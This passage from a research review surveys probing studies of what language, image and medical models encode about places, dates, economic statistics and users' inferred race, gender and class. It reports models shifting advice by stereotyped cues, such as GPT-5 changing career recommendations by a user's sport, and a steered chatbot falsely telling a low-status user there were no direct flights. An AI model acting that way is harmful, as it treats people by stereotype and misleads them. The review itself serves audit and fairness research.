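| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

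The entity vectors match Pythia, a smaller open language model, on coordinates and are about level with Llama-2 on year of death. They have an unfair advantage, because Barenholtz supplied the correct identity of each place and person, which a language model has to infer from the name. Both the vectors and the list of places also come from Wikipedia. Even so, Llama-2's typical error on places is less than a third of the vectors' error, which would be hard to guess from the R² values alone.

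Another of Barenholtz's tests gives more support to the idea of a map. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear model could predict from the country label, and R² for coordinates fell to almost nothing. But a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Presumably the large differences between countries had dominated the original probe's weights. When Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to encode a fair amount of within-country geography that static word vectors lack.

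When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method failed, with R² below zero. This is a harsh test, because without the Americas a probe is never trained on the longitudes it must predict, and Llama-2's median error there was about 150°. Leaving out periods of history gave more mixed results. In the three middle periods, where the training data included both earlier and later deaths, Llama-2's median error was 97 to 133 years, against 156 to 183 for GloVe. The errors were much larger for the earliest and latest periods.

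Barenholtz shows that we can't conclude a model has a map just because a linear probe predicts the coordinates of places left out of the probe's training data, since word vectors pass that test too. This doesn't show that language models have no map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim it does. The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, so larger ones may encode more of the detail within countries. A comparison of probe scores also can't refute experiments that change activations and measure the effect on the output.

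### Why word counts contain geography

It may seem odd that word counts hold so much information about distance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. They start from how often two words *i* and *j* appear near each other, *P*ᵢⱼ, and compare it with the rate we would expect if the words were unrelated, *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ:

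*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

If "June" and "July" occur together three times as often as chance predicts, *M* is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If "June" and "December" occur together as often as chance predicts, *M* is 0. Word-embedding methods such as Word2Vec approximately learn this table's leading eigenvectors, which are its strongest patterns.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that *M* depends only on how far apart two words are in time or space, so June and July have the same value as October and November. Under this assumption, the strongest patterns for the twelve months are a sine and a cosine wave with a period of one year. Month number *t* gets coordinates proportional to cos(2π*t*/12) and sin(2π*t*/12), which puts the months in a circle like the numbers on a clock. Historical years form an open curve because the sequence of years doesn't repeat. For the 48 contiguous US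 states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the country. A linear probe can add up such waves to approximate latitude or longitude, and more waves give a closer approximation.

The proofs apply to word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models. The circle of months remained even after they deleted all the data on months occurring together, because words like "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. They expect geographic shapes to be similarly robust.

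This makes the dispute less clear-cut than a choice between statistics and a map. Under the theory, a rough map is already among the strongest patterns in the word vectors before anyone trains a probe on coordinates. Barenholtz's baseline may do well partly because word counts also contain a rough map. Real text only roughly fits the assumption, though, since London presumably appears with Sydney more often than the distance between them would suggest.

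### Does the model use the map?

A map inside a model is a representation in the strictest sense only if the model uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that this use must also explain why the system succeeds at a task, because resemblances between internal states and the world are common and may be coincidental. The standard example is a rat's place cells, whose connections mirror the layout of its surroundings. According to several models of navigation, the rat uses this correspondence to find short routes.

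There is some evidence that language models use their representations of place and time. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. They fixed one "time neuron" in the 7B model at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. Switching off one "space neuron" did the most damage to predictions about climate zones, and switching off another often hurt predictions of the word "Europe".

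In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the locations encoded in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained a probe for coordinates and used it to shift a city's activation so that the decoded position moved closer to the true one or further from it. Shifts towards the true position improved both a classifier's prediction of the city's country from the last layer and the model's own prediction of the country as the next word. Shifts away made both worse.

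Moving an activation towards a city's true position probably also moves it towards the right country, so the experiment would give the same result if the model used only the country. A better test would move a city's represented position within its country and check whether the model's answer about, for example, the nearest large town changes to match.

### Events and their dates

The evidence that models use the information they encode is stronger for dates. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change over time. For example, a model should complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with Real Madrid, but with Juventus if the year is 2020. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on facts it had completed correctly for at least two years that have different answers.

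The first experiment blocked attention to the year from different parts of the sentence. In the early and middle layers, the prediction worsened most when the name's tokens couldn't attend to the year. From the middle layers onward, it worsened when the prompt's last token couldn't. The year therefore reaches the answer both through the name and directly, and for most questions the model uses both routes.

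Next, they copied the activation at the end of the name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. The score for the first year's answer rose, the score for the second year's answer fell, and the scores for other years' answers hardly changed. This shows that the activation at "Ronaldo" already depends on the year and that this difference affects the model's answer.

Most of what the year changes is specific to Ronaldo. Niwa and colleagues used other names to estimate a general "2010" component that the model might add to whatever name follows, but this component reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The result is good evidence that the model uses dates, though the process seems closer to looking up the right entry for a person than to reading a position off a common timeline.

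*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) suggests that people and events also work as markers of time. It examines transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a small number of learned features, and reports a feature for the names of contemporary public figures as early as layer 4 and one for the language of the coronavirus pandemic by layer 7. Such markers may partly explain how Gurnee and Tegmark's probes dated headlines. One of their examples describes pilgrims as "socially distanced", which is enough for a good guess at the year. Barenholtz didn't test headlines, so we don't know how well word vectors would date them.

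*The Other Mind* (2025) finds that the early layers of ten models treat years as numbers, encoding them on a roughly logarithmic scale where 100 and 200 are much further apart than 1900 and 2000. In deeper layers, a year's distance from a reference year also matters. The two patterns end up about equally strong in the Llama models, whereas in the Qwen models the later one largely replaces the earlier one.

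A model's choice of tense seems to depend much less on the dates of events. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests models on 29 openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". If models used the date of each event, they should favour the present or future tense for events near or after the end of their training data. They mostly continued in the past tense, and fine-tuned versions did so even more. Sentences that begin this way are probably in the past tense most of the time, so this result doesn't show that the dates are missing from the activations.

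*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes a method for finding information about time and place using only finished text embeddings, without a trained probe or access to the model's internal layers. An outside auditor could use a similar method on a closed service that returns embeddings, although it wouldn't show what a chatbot does with the information.

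### Economic facts that the model doesn't state

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England used probes to estimate statistics about regions and companies. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They then compared the number the model wrote with the prediction of a ridge regression on the last token's activation in layer 25 of 32. No state had counties in both the training and the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising state averages.

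They measured success with rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put all the counties or firms in the right order and 0 if there is no relation.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| County income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Share of county mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
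| Firm's total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Firm's cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Firm's price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The written answers did well for common statistics like population and unemployment, but the probe usually did much better for rarer ones. For burglary rates in EU regions, the written answers had a correlation of −0.43, compared with 0.62 for the probe. The probe's advantage also appeared in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

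Letting a model reason before answering didn't close the gap. Buckmann and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model it was built on. QwQ-32B was much more accurate on the three county statistics where the ordinary model did worst, but not consistently better on the others. On most statistics, a probe on the ordinary model was still more accurate than either model's answers.

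Part of the probe's advantage comes from having seen true values for other counties, which the model didn't get in its prompt. Fifty examples were enough for the probe to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. The researchers also trained a small neural network without true values for the target statistic, using the true values of other statistics and the model's own written answers for the target. This beat the written answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. Training on other statistics alone usually did worse than the written answers, so there doesn't seem to be one general direction for "large number".

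The paper's subtitle is "LLMs know more than they say", which is true in the sense that the activations allow better estimates than the text. This doesn't show that Llama stores a mortgage figure for every county, because a probe can estimate the figure from signs of income, region and industry. An economist could do the same for a county whose statistics they had never seen. The errors fit this explanation, since the probe's estimates of county population were reasonable but not exact, while the written answers were often exact. Barenholtz notes that earlier researchers predicted the population and GDP of countries and cities from Word2Vec, so a word-vector baseline would be useful here too.

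These estimates matter for an audit even if the model never stored the figures. When a user mentions their county, the model's activations may indicate fairly well how many residents are behind on their mortgages. Buckmann and colleagues didn't test whether this information affects anything else the model writes, such as advice about a loan.

### Which regions the models encode well

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, trained coordinate probes on many older models, from very small ones to Llama-2. Larger models gave better predictions on every continent, but the gaps between continents didn't shrink significantly, and errors became more unequal across countries.

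They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every country has the same error and close to 1 if one country has almost all the error. For two countries with errors *a* and *b*, it is |*a* − *b*| / 2(*a* + *b*). If a larger model cuts the errors from 10 and 20 to 4 and 14, both fall by 6, yet the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.28. A rising coefficient therefore means that scale alone hasn't made the errors more equal, though larger models may still be more accurate for every country.

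The errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. They tended to be smaller for countries whose names appear more often in a sample of training text, although the correlation was mild. The population of a place made no difference.

Some of this unevenness may come from the probe rather than the language model. Godey and colleagues used Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places, which relies on English Wikipedia. By Barenholtz's count, the list has 2,406 usable places in Africa and 9,953 in the Americas, so a probe trains on far fewer African names. The error measure may also exaggerate errors in Oceania. Chen and colleagues point out that squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line.

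Tests of written answers avoid these problems and also find regional gaps. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, reports the worst results for content about Africa and Asia across all the model families and sizes it covers. Models did well on content about South America, where Godey and colleagues found large errors. North American content makes up 78% of the benchmark, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of its performance on the regions where it does worst.

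Detail is also scarce within well-known cities. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without further training, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5-9B produced worse matches than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Gemma 4 12B produced only slightly better ones.

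Chu and colleagues then trained the models on some neighbourhoods and tested them on others. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling places from training, because a string of digits works like a unique label. Models that received them as a continuous vector did better in neighbourhoods they hadn't seen. Nearby places can have different digits, so a model that reads coordinates as text has to learn which places are close together.

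Even precise geography inside a model wouldn't guarantee balanced answers. In *Geography According to ChatGPT* (2026), Janowicz, Mai and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 the request "Name a country, please." 200 times at a low temperature, a setting that makes answers less varied. It named Japan 168 times. When they changed the wording to "Please name a country.", Canada was the most common answer, with 104. They also cite work on 11 models and about 300 kinds of geographic feature, in which the default answers leaned towards the United States and the West. All 11 models consistently chose the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo. The tendency to repeat the same default answers may be growing, since the older ChatGPT-3.5 seems to give more varied answers than newer models.

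## What a chatbot infers about its user

A chatbot can retrieve a footballer's club from its weights, but it usually has no stored facts about its user. It has only the conversation, in which people reveal a lot about themselves through their names, jobs, hobbies and questions. Probes can estimate a user's age, gender, race or income from the model's activations during the conversation, sometimes very accurately. It is less clear whether these estimates reflect the person or only the words they used.

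### How the estimate builds up

The chatbot computes each reply from the whole conversation, so the activation at the end of the newest message can reflect cues from all the earlier ones. The model doesn't keep a separate profile of the user. A researcher can get a running estimate of what it infers about the user by applying a probe after every message.

Suppose a gender probe gives a score *s*, and the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns it into the probability that the user is a woman. After a question about Python, the score is 0, so the probability is 50%. A mention of softball raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73%. If the user then mentions becoming a father last year, the score might drop to −4 and the probability to 2%.

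A chatbot's estimate of a user's traits can also fade as the conversation continues. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), simulated users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status and then chatted about neutral topics for six rounds. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B still recovered each trait more than 90% of the time, but on OLMo 2 7B their accuracy for age fell to 67%.

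### From stated traits to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether a probe trained on openly stated traits also responds to indirect cues. They wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), with every combination equally common. They added 500 messages, such as programming tasks, that revealed nothing personal, and translated a quarter of all prompts into ten languages. Then they trained a probe for each trait on the last token's activation in each layer of four open models.

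In the three larger models, the best probes had an AUC above 0.98 for all three traits. In OLMo2-1B it was above 0.92.

The dialogues also mentioned other people, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "rich". It could still succeed by detecting the phrase "I'm poor", so the harder tests left such phrases out. In one test message, a pregnant user describes how "a poor Black man" gave up his seat for her. The probes remained accurate on these messages too.

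The probes also worked on names, even though they were trained on dialogues that stated the traits outright. In Magistral, the gender probe separated common American women's first names from men's with an AUC of 0.989. The race probe separated the surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984.

For occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probe scores with US government data on 50 jobs. The last two columns show rank correlations:

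| Model | AUC on stated traits | Gender score and share of women in the job | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The results for food, music, clothes and vehicles were similar but weaker. For pairs of items that got different ratings in a survey of 398 Americans, GPT-OSS's order matched the survey's 80% of the time on gender and race and 68% on class, compared with 50% for guessing. For clothes and class, the figure was only 51%.

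These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could sample passages that mention each job or sport and count how often the person was a woman. The counts correlated with the gender scores at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports.

The transfer from "I'm a woman" to "I work as a nanny" shows that the two produce similar activations, but not that the model has concluded anything about this particular nanny. Static word vectors already place jobs along an axis from male to female, though they contain no representation of a user. A comparison with such vectors, like the one Barenholtz made for places, would show how much of the match with workforce data comes from the words alone.

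### From a sport to a career

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether such cues affect advice by putting a sport into the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a chat, as if the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier conversation. The user then asked which of two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, would suit them. The researchers used 200 pairs of jobs and ran each question five times.

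With a male-associated sport in memory, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time. For female-associated sports, the paper's text reports 62.5% stereotypically male jobs, but the caption of the matching chart describes the percentages as shares of stereotypical recommendations, which would mean 62.5% female jobs and 37.5% male ones. The sport therefore shifted the recommendations by about 20 or 45 percentage points, depending on the reading, which is a large effect either way.

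When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. A test that states the user's gender would therefore have found almost no stereotyped advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that GPT-5 encodes gender from the sport a user mentions and acts on it. But they examined only GPT-5's outputs, so the model may instead have linked the sport directly to the job.

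The evidence from open models doesn't settle this either. Adding the probes' directions to the activations changed the model's answers when users asked it to guess facts about them, such as whether their name was Luna or Max, or whether they lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. The career question doesn't call for such a guess. A direct test would remove the gender direction and check whether the sport still shifts the career advice, as researchers have done with names in hiring decisions.

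*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of conversations about film recommendations that were identical except for cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and measured how much the cues changed the models' activations. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White users did so in none. For the cues with strong effects, pairs with larger changes in activations generally had larger changes in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

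Subtracting five times the component along the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of race-associated films by 9 to 13 percentage points, while a random direction had almost no effect. Subtracting that much reverses the component instead of deleting it. Yan and colleagues note that the direction may carry the topic of the cue as well as the user's identity, because a cue such as a Kwanzaa celebration can also be the subject of a film.

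### When the cues contradict the user

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether a model keeps guessing a user's gender after the user has stated it. They used 14,000 simulated conversations, some of which mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a particular group.

When users hadn't stated their race, discussing stereotypically Asian interests raised the rate at which Gemma's probe predicted "Asian" from 7.4% to 98.8% of conversations. For Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%. Stating a trait reduced such effects but didn't always prevent them. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

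These guesses hardly ever appeared explicitly in the models' answers. When the user asked "What is my race?", the answer named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

The probe results call for some caution. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes only on short introductions, so a conversation about miso soup differs a lot from the training data. In conversations without any stereotypes, the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards predicting that the user was a child, which suggests that part of what they detect is unrelated to the user.

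Steering towards the user's stated identity largely corrected the models. Steering towards "no information" didn't work for users who hadn't stated one, and answers to indirect requests, such as the one for a story, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It may be easier to change what a model infers about a user than to stop it from inferring anything.

### Showing users the estimate

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents the first working system that shows users what a chatbot infers about them and lets them change it. The prototype, TalkTuner, places a panel next to a chat with Llama 2 13B. The panel shows the user's estimated age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four start as "unknown". Users can set a trait themselves, and the chatbot then rewrites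 its answer.

The system uses two kinds of probe. To estimate a trait, the software appends an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and a reading probe reads the activation at that sentence's last token. A control probe, trained on activations from the end of the user's own message, provides the direction for changing the estimate. When the user sets a trait, the software adds this direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29.

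To check the controls, Chen and colleagues steered the model towards opposite values of a trait, such as high and low status, and had GPT-4 judge which answer went with which value. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 80% to 93% when they steered with the reading probes' directions instead. Some effects were unexpected. For example, when they set the user's status to low, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

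Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Many were surprised that the estimate existed, five found it uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, they rated their desire to see it at 6.1 out of 7 on average. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after he lowered his status setting. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way and said this made her sad.

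After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, but a panel that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

A wrong estimate of the user can still be informative about the chatbot. The panel showed one man as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. Chen and colleagues saw wrong estimates match the chatbot's replies in this way several times.

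### The person or the words

The reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much of this accuracy the text alone could explain. A classifier that only counted short sequences of text in the conversations, with no access to activations, reached 92% to 98%. The role-played users made their traits so obvious that a probe could hardly do better. Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether the model has an internal representation of the user.

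Viegas (2024), one of TalkTuner's designers, raised the same question in a talk, using the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe predicts a wealthy user, but it may be detecting the mention of an expensive car rather than the user's wealth. Testing it on a message from a chauffeur who drives a Rolls-Royce all day would help to distinguish the two.

Real conversations are a harder test, because people don't write them to reveal their demographics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used more than 34,000 conversations whose users had reported their own traits. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B mostly did slightly better than chance. Their best scores were around 70 out of 100, even with just two equally common groups to choose between. When asked directly to name seven traits, Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, did better than always guessing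 the most common group only for gender and English proficiency.

Next, the researchers added questions about salary, benefits, law, politics and health to the end of each conversation. The recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation was usually the best predictor of the advice. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of a job search lowered it.

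A chatbot's answers can differ between groups even if the model never infers who the user is, because groups talk about different topics. Younger people, for example, talk more about job searches, and they got slightly lower salary figures. But accounting for topics reduced the influence of demographic traits by only about 14%, so topics explain only part of these small differences.

These results cast doubt on the strongest claims about user models in the case of a single ordinary conversation. They don't rule out larger effects in other settings. The participants were paid, and most started from a prompt or a type of topic the researchers had set. A chatbot that remembers a user's name, job and hundreds of past conversations also has many more cues.

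### What followed the dashboard

Few tools have built on TalkTuner. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven interfaces that expose a model's internals. Only three were for ordinary users, and TalkTuner was still the only one that showed information about the user. The other two show the chatbot's own predicted traits.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tests a display that predicts from a user's instructions how empathetic, flattering or toxic a custom chatbot will be. Participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so they had reason to use the predictions. Worryingly, the display increased their trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised its design.

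Huang and colleagues also propose a successor to TalkTuner called Latent Mirror, which nobody has built. A user who wonders why a chatbot keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes could use it to trace the suggestions to an inferred illness and the one message that prompted that inference, then suppress the inference and compare the answers. A company could use the same record of inferences to target advertisements.

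Researchers have made more progress on reading a chatbot's estimate of its user than on showing that estimate to users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a new extraction method with linear probes, and other researchers train models to describe a user's traits in words.

### Asking a model to guess

A simpler approach is to ask the model directly about the user. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They prompted each model to infer whether the writer lives in a city or the countryside, along with the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status and education. The questions reveal none of this, so the right response is to decline.

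The paper's main measure is the response rate, the share of questions for which a model made a definite guess. GPT-4.1 mini guessed "male" for 157 of the 212 questions and "female" for 53, so its response rate for gender was 99%. Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also guessed nearly every time, whereas GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models didn't consistently guess less often. Some models often made one kind of guess but rarely another. For example, Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education for over 95% of the questions.

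The models mostly guessed that users were male, White, urban, well educated and well off. Their explanations relied on stereotypes. One model attributed the cruise question to a woman because women supposedly plan ahead, and to a city dweller because cruise terminals are in cities.

DAIQ measures what models say when asked to speculate, which doesn't show that they make the same guesses when they simply answer the question. To look for such guesses, Panda and colleagues compared three models' ordinary answers with their answers to the same questions when the prompt stated the user's gender. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to those for the gender that the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed male, its ordinary answers were an average distance of 0.93 from the answers for male users and 0.96 from those for female users. The models could be guessing gender without saying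 so, but the difference could also arise if they comment more when the stated gender is unexpected.

Instructing the models to decline when evidence was missing removed most of the guesses, but it may have changed only the models' stated answers. GPT-5 declined nearly every time in DAIQ, yet its career advice changed with the user's sport.

### When a guess is useful

Some inferences help the user. The man who received suggestions for dresses would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men. Yan and colleagues note that a child may benefit from age-appropriate films, so removing all information about age from a model could do harm.

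A model's guess about a user can be a problem even if it is usually right. If nine in ten nurses are women, a model that assumes every nurse is a woman is right 90% of the time but wrong about every male nurse. Even a correct guess can be irrelevant, since a user's gender is no reason to recommend nursing over medicine. How the model uses the guess also matters. Listing cheaper flights first might help someone on a low income, but saying there are no direct flights when there are some would mislead them whatever they earn.

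A chatbot's guess about a user's trait seems easiest to defend when the trait matters for the answer and the user can see and correct the guess. Current chatbots rarely let users do this. If a user states a trait, the chatbot should give that statement more weight than a guess based on the user's hobbies.

### Binary categories and American data

The categories used in these studies limit what an auditor can conclude. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's race probe distinguishes only Black from White, so the score it gives an Asian user has no clear meaning. Chen and colleagues dropped non-binary users from TalkTuner because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Neplenbroek and colleagues included non-binary users in their 2025 study. When these users mentioned stereotypically male or female interests, the probe for Gemma predicted the stereotyped gender more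 often than the one they had stated.

Much of the evidence is also American. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used US names, workforce statistics and survey answers, and found that a French and a Chinese model reproduced the American patterns. They suggest that shared English-language training data has spread US stereotypes. They didn't compare the models with French or Chinese statistics, so we don't know whether the models would match their own countries' patterns as well or better. US reference data can also make a correct guess count as an error. A model that identified an Italian named Andrea as a man would be marked wrong, because Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in the United States.

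## People and places in models of images, medical scans and satellite data

Models that process images also encode information about people and places. This information can come from a face, a street sign, or patterns in a lung scan that radiologists can't see. Medical scans are the best-studied case because researchers have argued for years over whether a model that encodes a patient's race also uses it.

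### Neurons for people and regions

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, combines an image model with a text model. OpenAI trained the two on pictures and captions from the internet so that each picture's embedding would lie close to its caption's embedding. Captions often name the people and places in a picture, so recognising those people and places makes the matching easier.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons near the end of the image model. One responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". The researchers compared such neurons to brain cells that neuroscientists had described in 2005, one of which responded to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

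Donald Trump was the only person with his own neuron in every CLIP model that researchers examined. They collected about 650 images that activated one such neuron to different degrees and labelled them by hand. When the activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, so moderate activity doesn't mean Trump is in the picture. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons, not through a neuron for each person.

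By a conservative estimate, about 4% of the neurons respond mainly to a region. They respond to the names of its countries and cities, its architecture, the faces of its most common ethnicity, and often its position on an unlabelled world map. One of three neurons for parts of Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its much more common medium-strength responses seemed to be mostly to ethnicity. A neuron that appears to detect a place may therefore usually be detecting people's appearance. OpenAI also reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America.

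Single neurons give an incomplete picture of what CLIP encodes. The model could often identify photographs taken by OpenAI staff as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes even from a particular neighbourhood, but OpenAI never found a San Francisco neuron. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a transformer version of CLIP rather than the older design Goh and colleagues had focused on. They found that each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images and corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars.

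Many neurons also encoded the same concept, so switching one off revealed little. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's output in one layer with its average, the model still classified 52.3% of images correctly, partly because later layers compensated. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when they replaced only what these neurons contribute through later attention heads and prevented the compensation.

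Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, add that the comparison with the brain is shaky, since one of the original neuroscientists now doubts that line of work. The main lesson for an audit is that failing to find a neuron that responds to someone proves very little, and removing such a neuron may not stop the model from recognising them.

### Race in medical scans

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't reliably do. (Later work usually calls the paper Gichoya et al., because the journal version lists Judy Gichoya first.) The researchers trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC for Black patients was at least 0.97, and at least 0.96 when a network was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained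 on. Networks also predicted race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, with AUCs above 0.8 within each collection.

It's still not entirely clear what the networks detect when they predict race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels with an AUC of at most 0.61. The networks' AUC stayed at 0.94 or above when image brightness was limited to hide differences in bone density. Networks could also predict race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

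Models may be able to predict race from medical images partly because of how hospitals take them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites one study that predicted race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, and another in which technical settings, such as the patient's position, contributed a lot to the prediction.

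All these networks were trained to predict race. To find out whether a model trained for another task also encodes race, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze its weights and replaced its last layer with a new one that predicts race. The new layer is in effect a probe on the network's final activations. The probe reached AUCs of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that disease models probably learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

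### What the frozen-model test leaves open

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) objected that this test can't show whether a model uses race. Suppose the last layer of each of two models receives the same two numbers for each scan: *d*, which tracks fluid around the lungs, and *r*, which is 1 for patients from one racial group and 0 for everyone else. Model A ignores *r* and uses *d* as its disease score, while model B uses *d* + 0.5*r*. If two patients both have *d* = 2 but only one has *r* = 1, model A gives both a score of 2, while model B gives the patient with *r* = 1 a score of 2.5 and the other a score of 2.

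Only model B uses race, but a new layer for predicting race would recover *r* perfectly from both models. The models differ only in their original last layer, which the test discards.

Glocker and colleagues then checked whether learning to detect disease had anything to do with the high scores. They ran the same test on networks with very different training, including one that had learned only from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and one with random weights. These are the AUCs for one of the X-ray collections:

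| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet model | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

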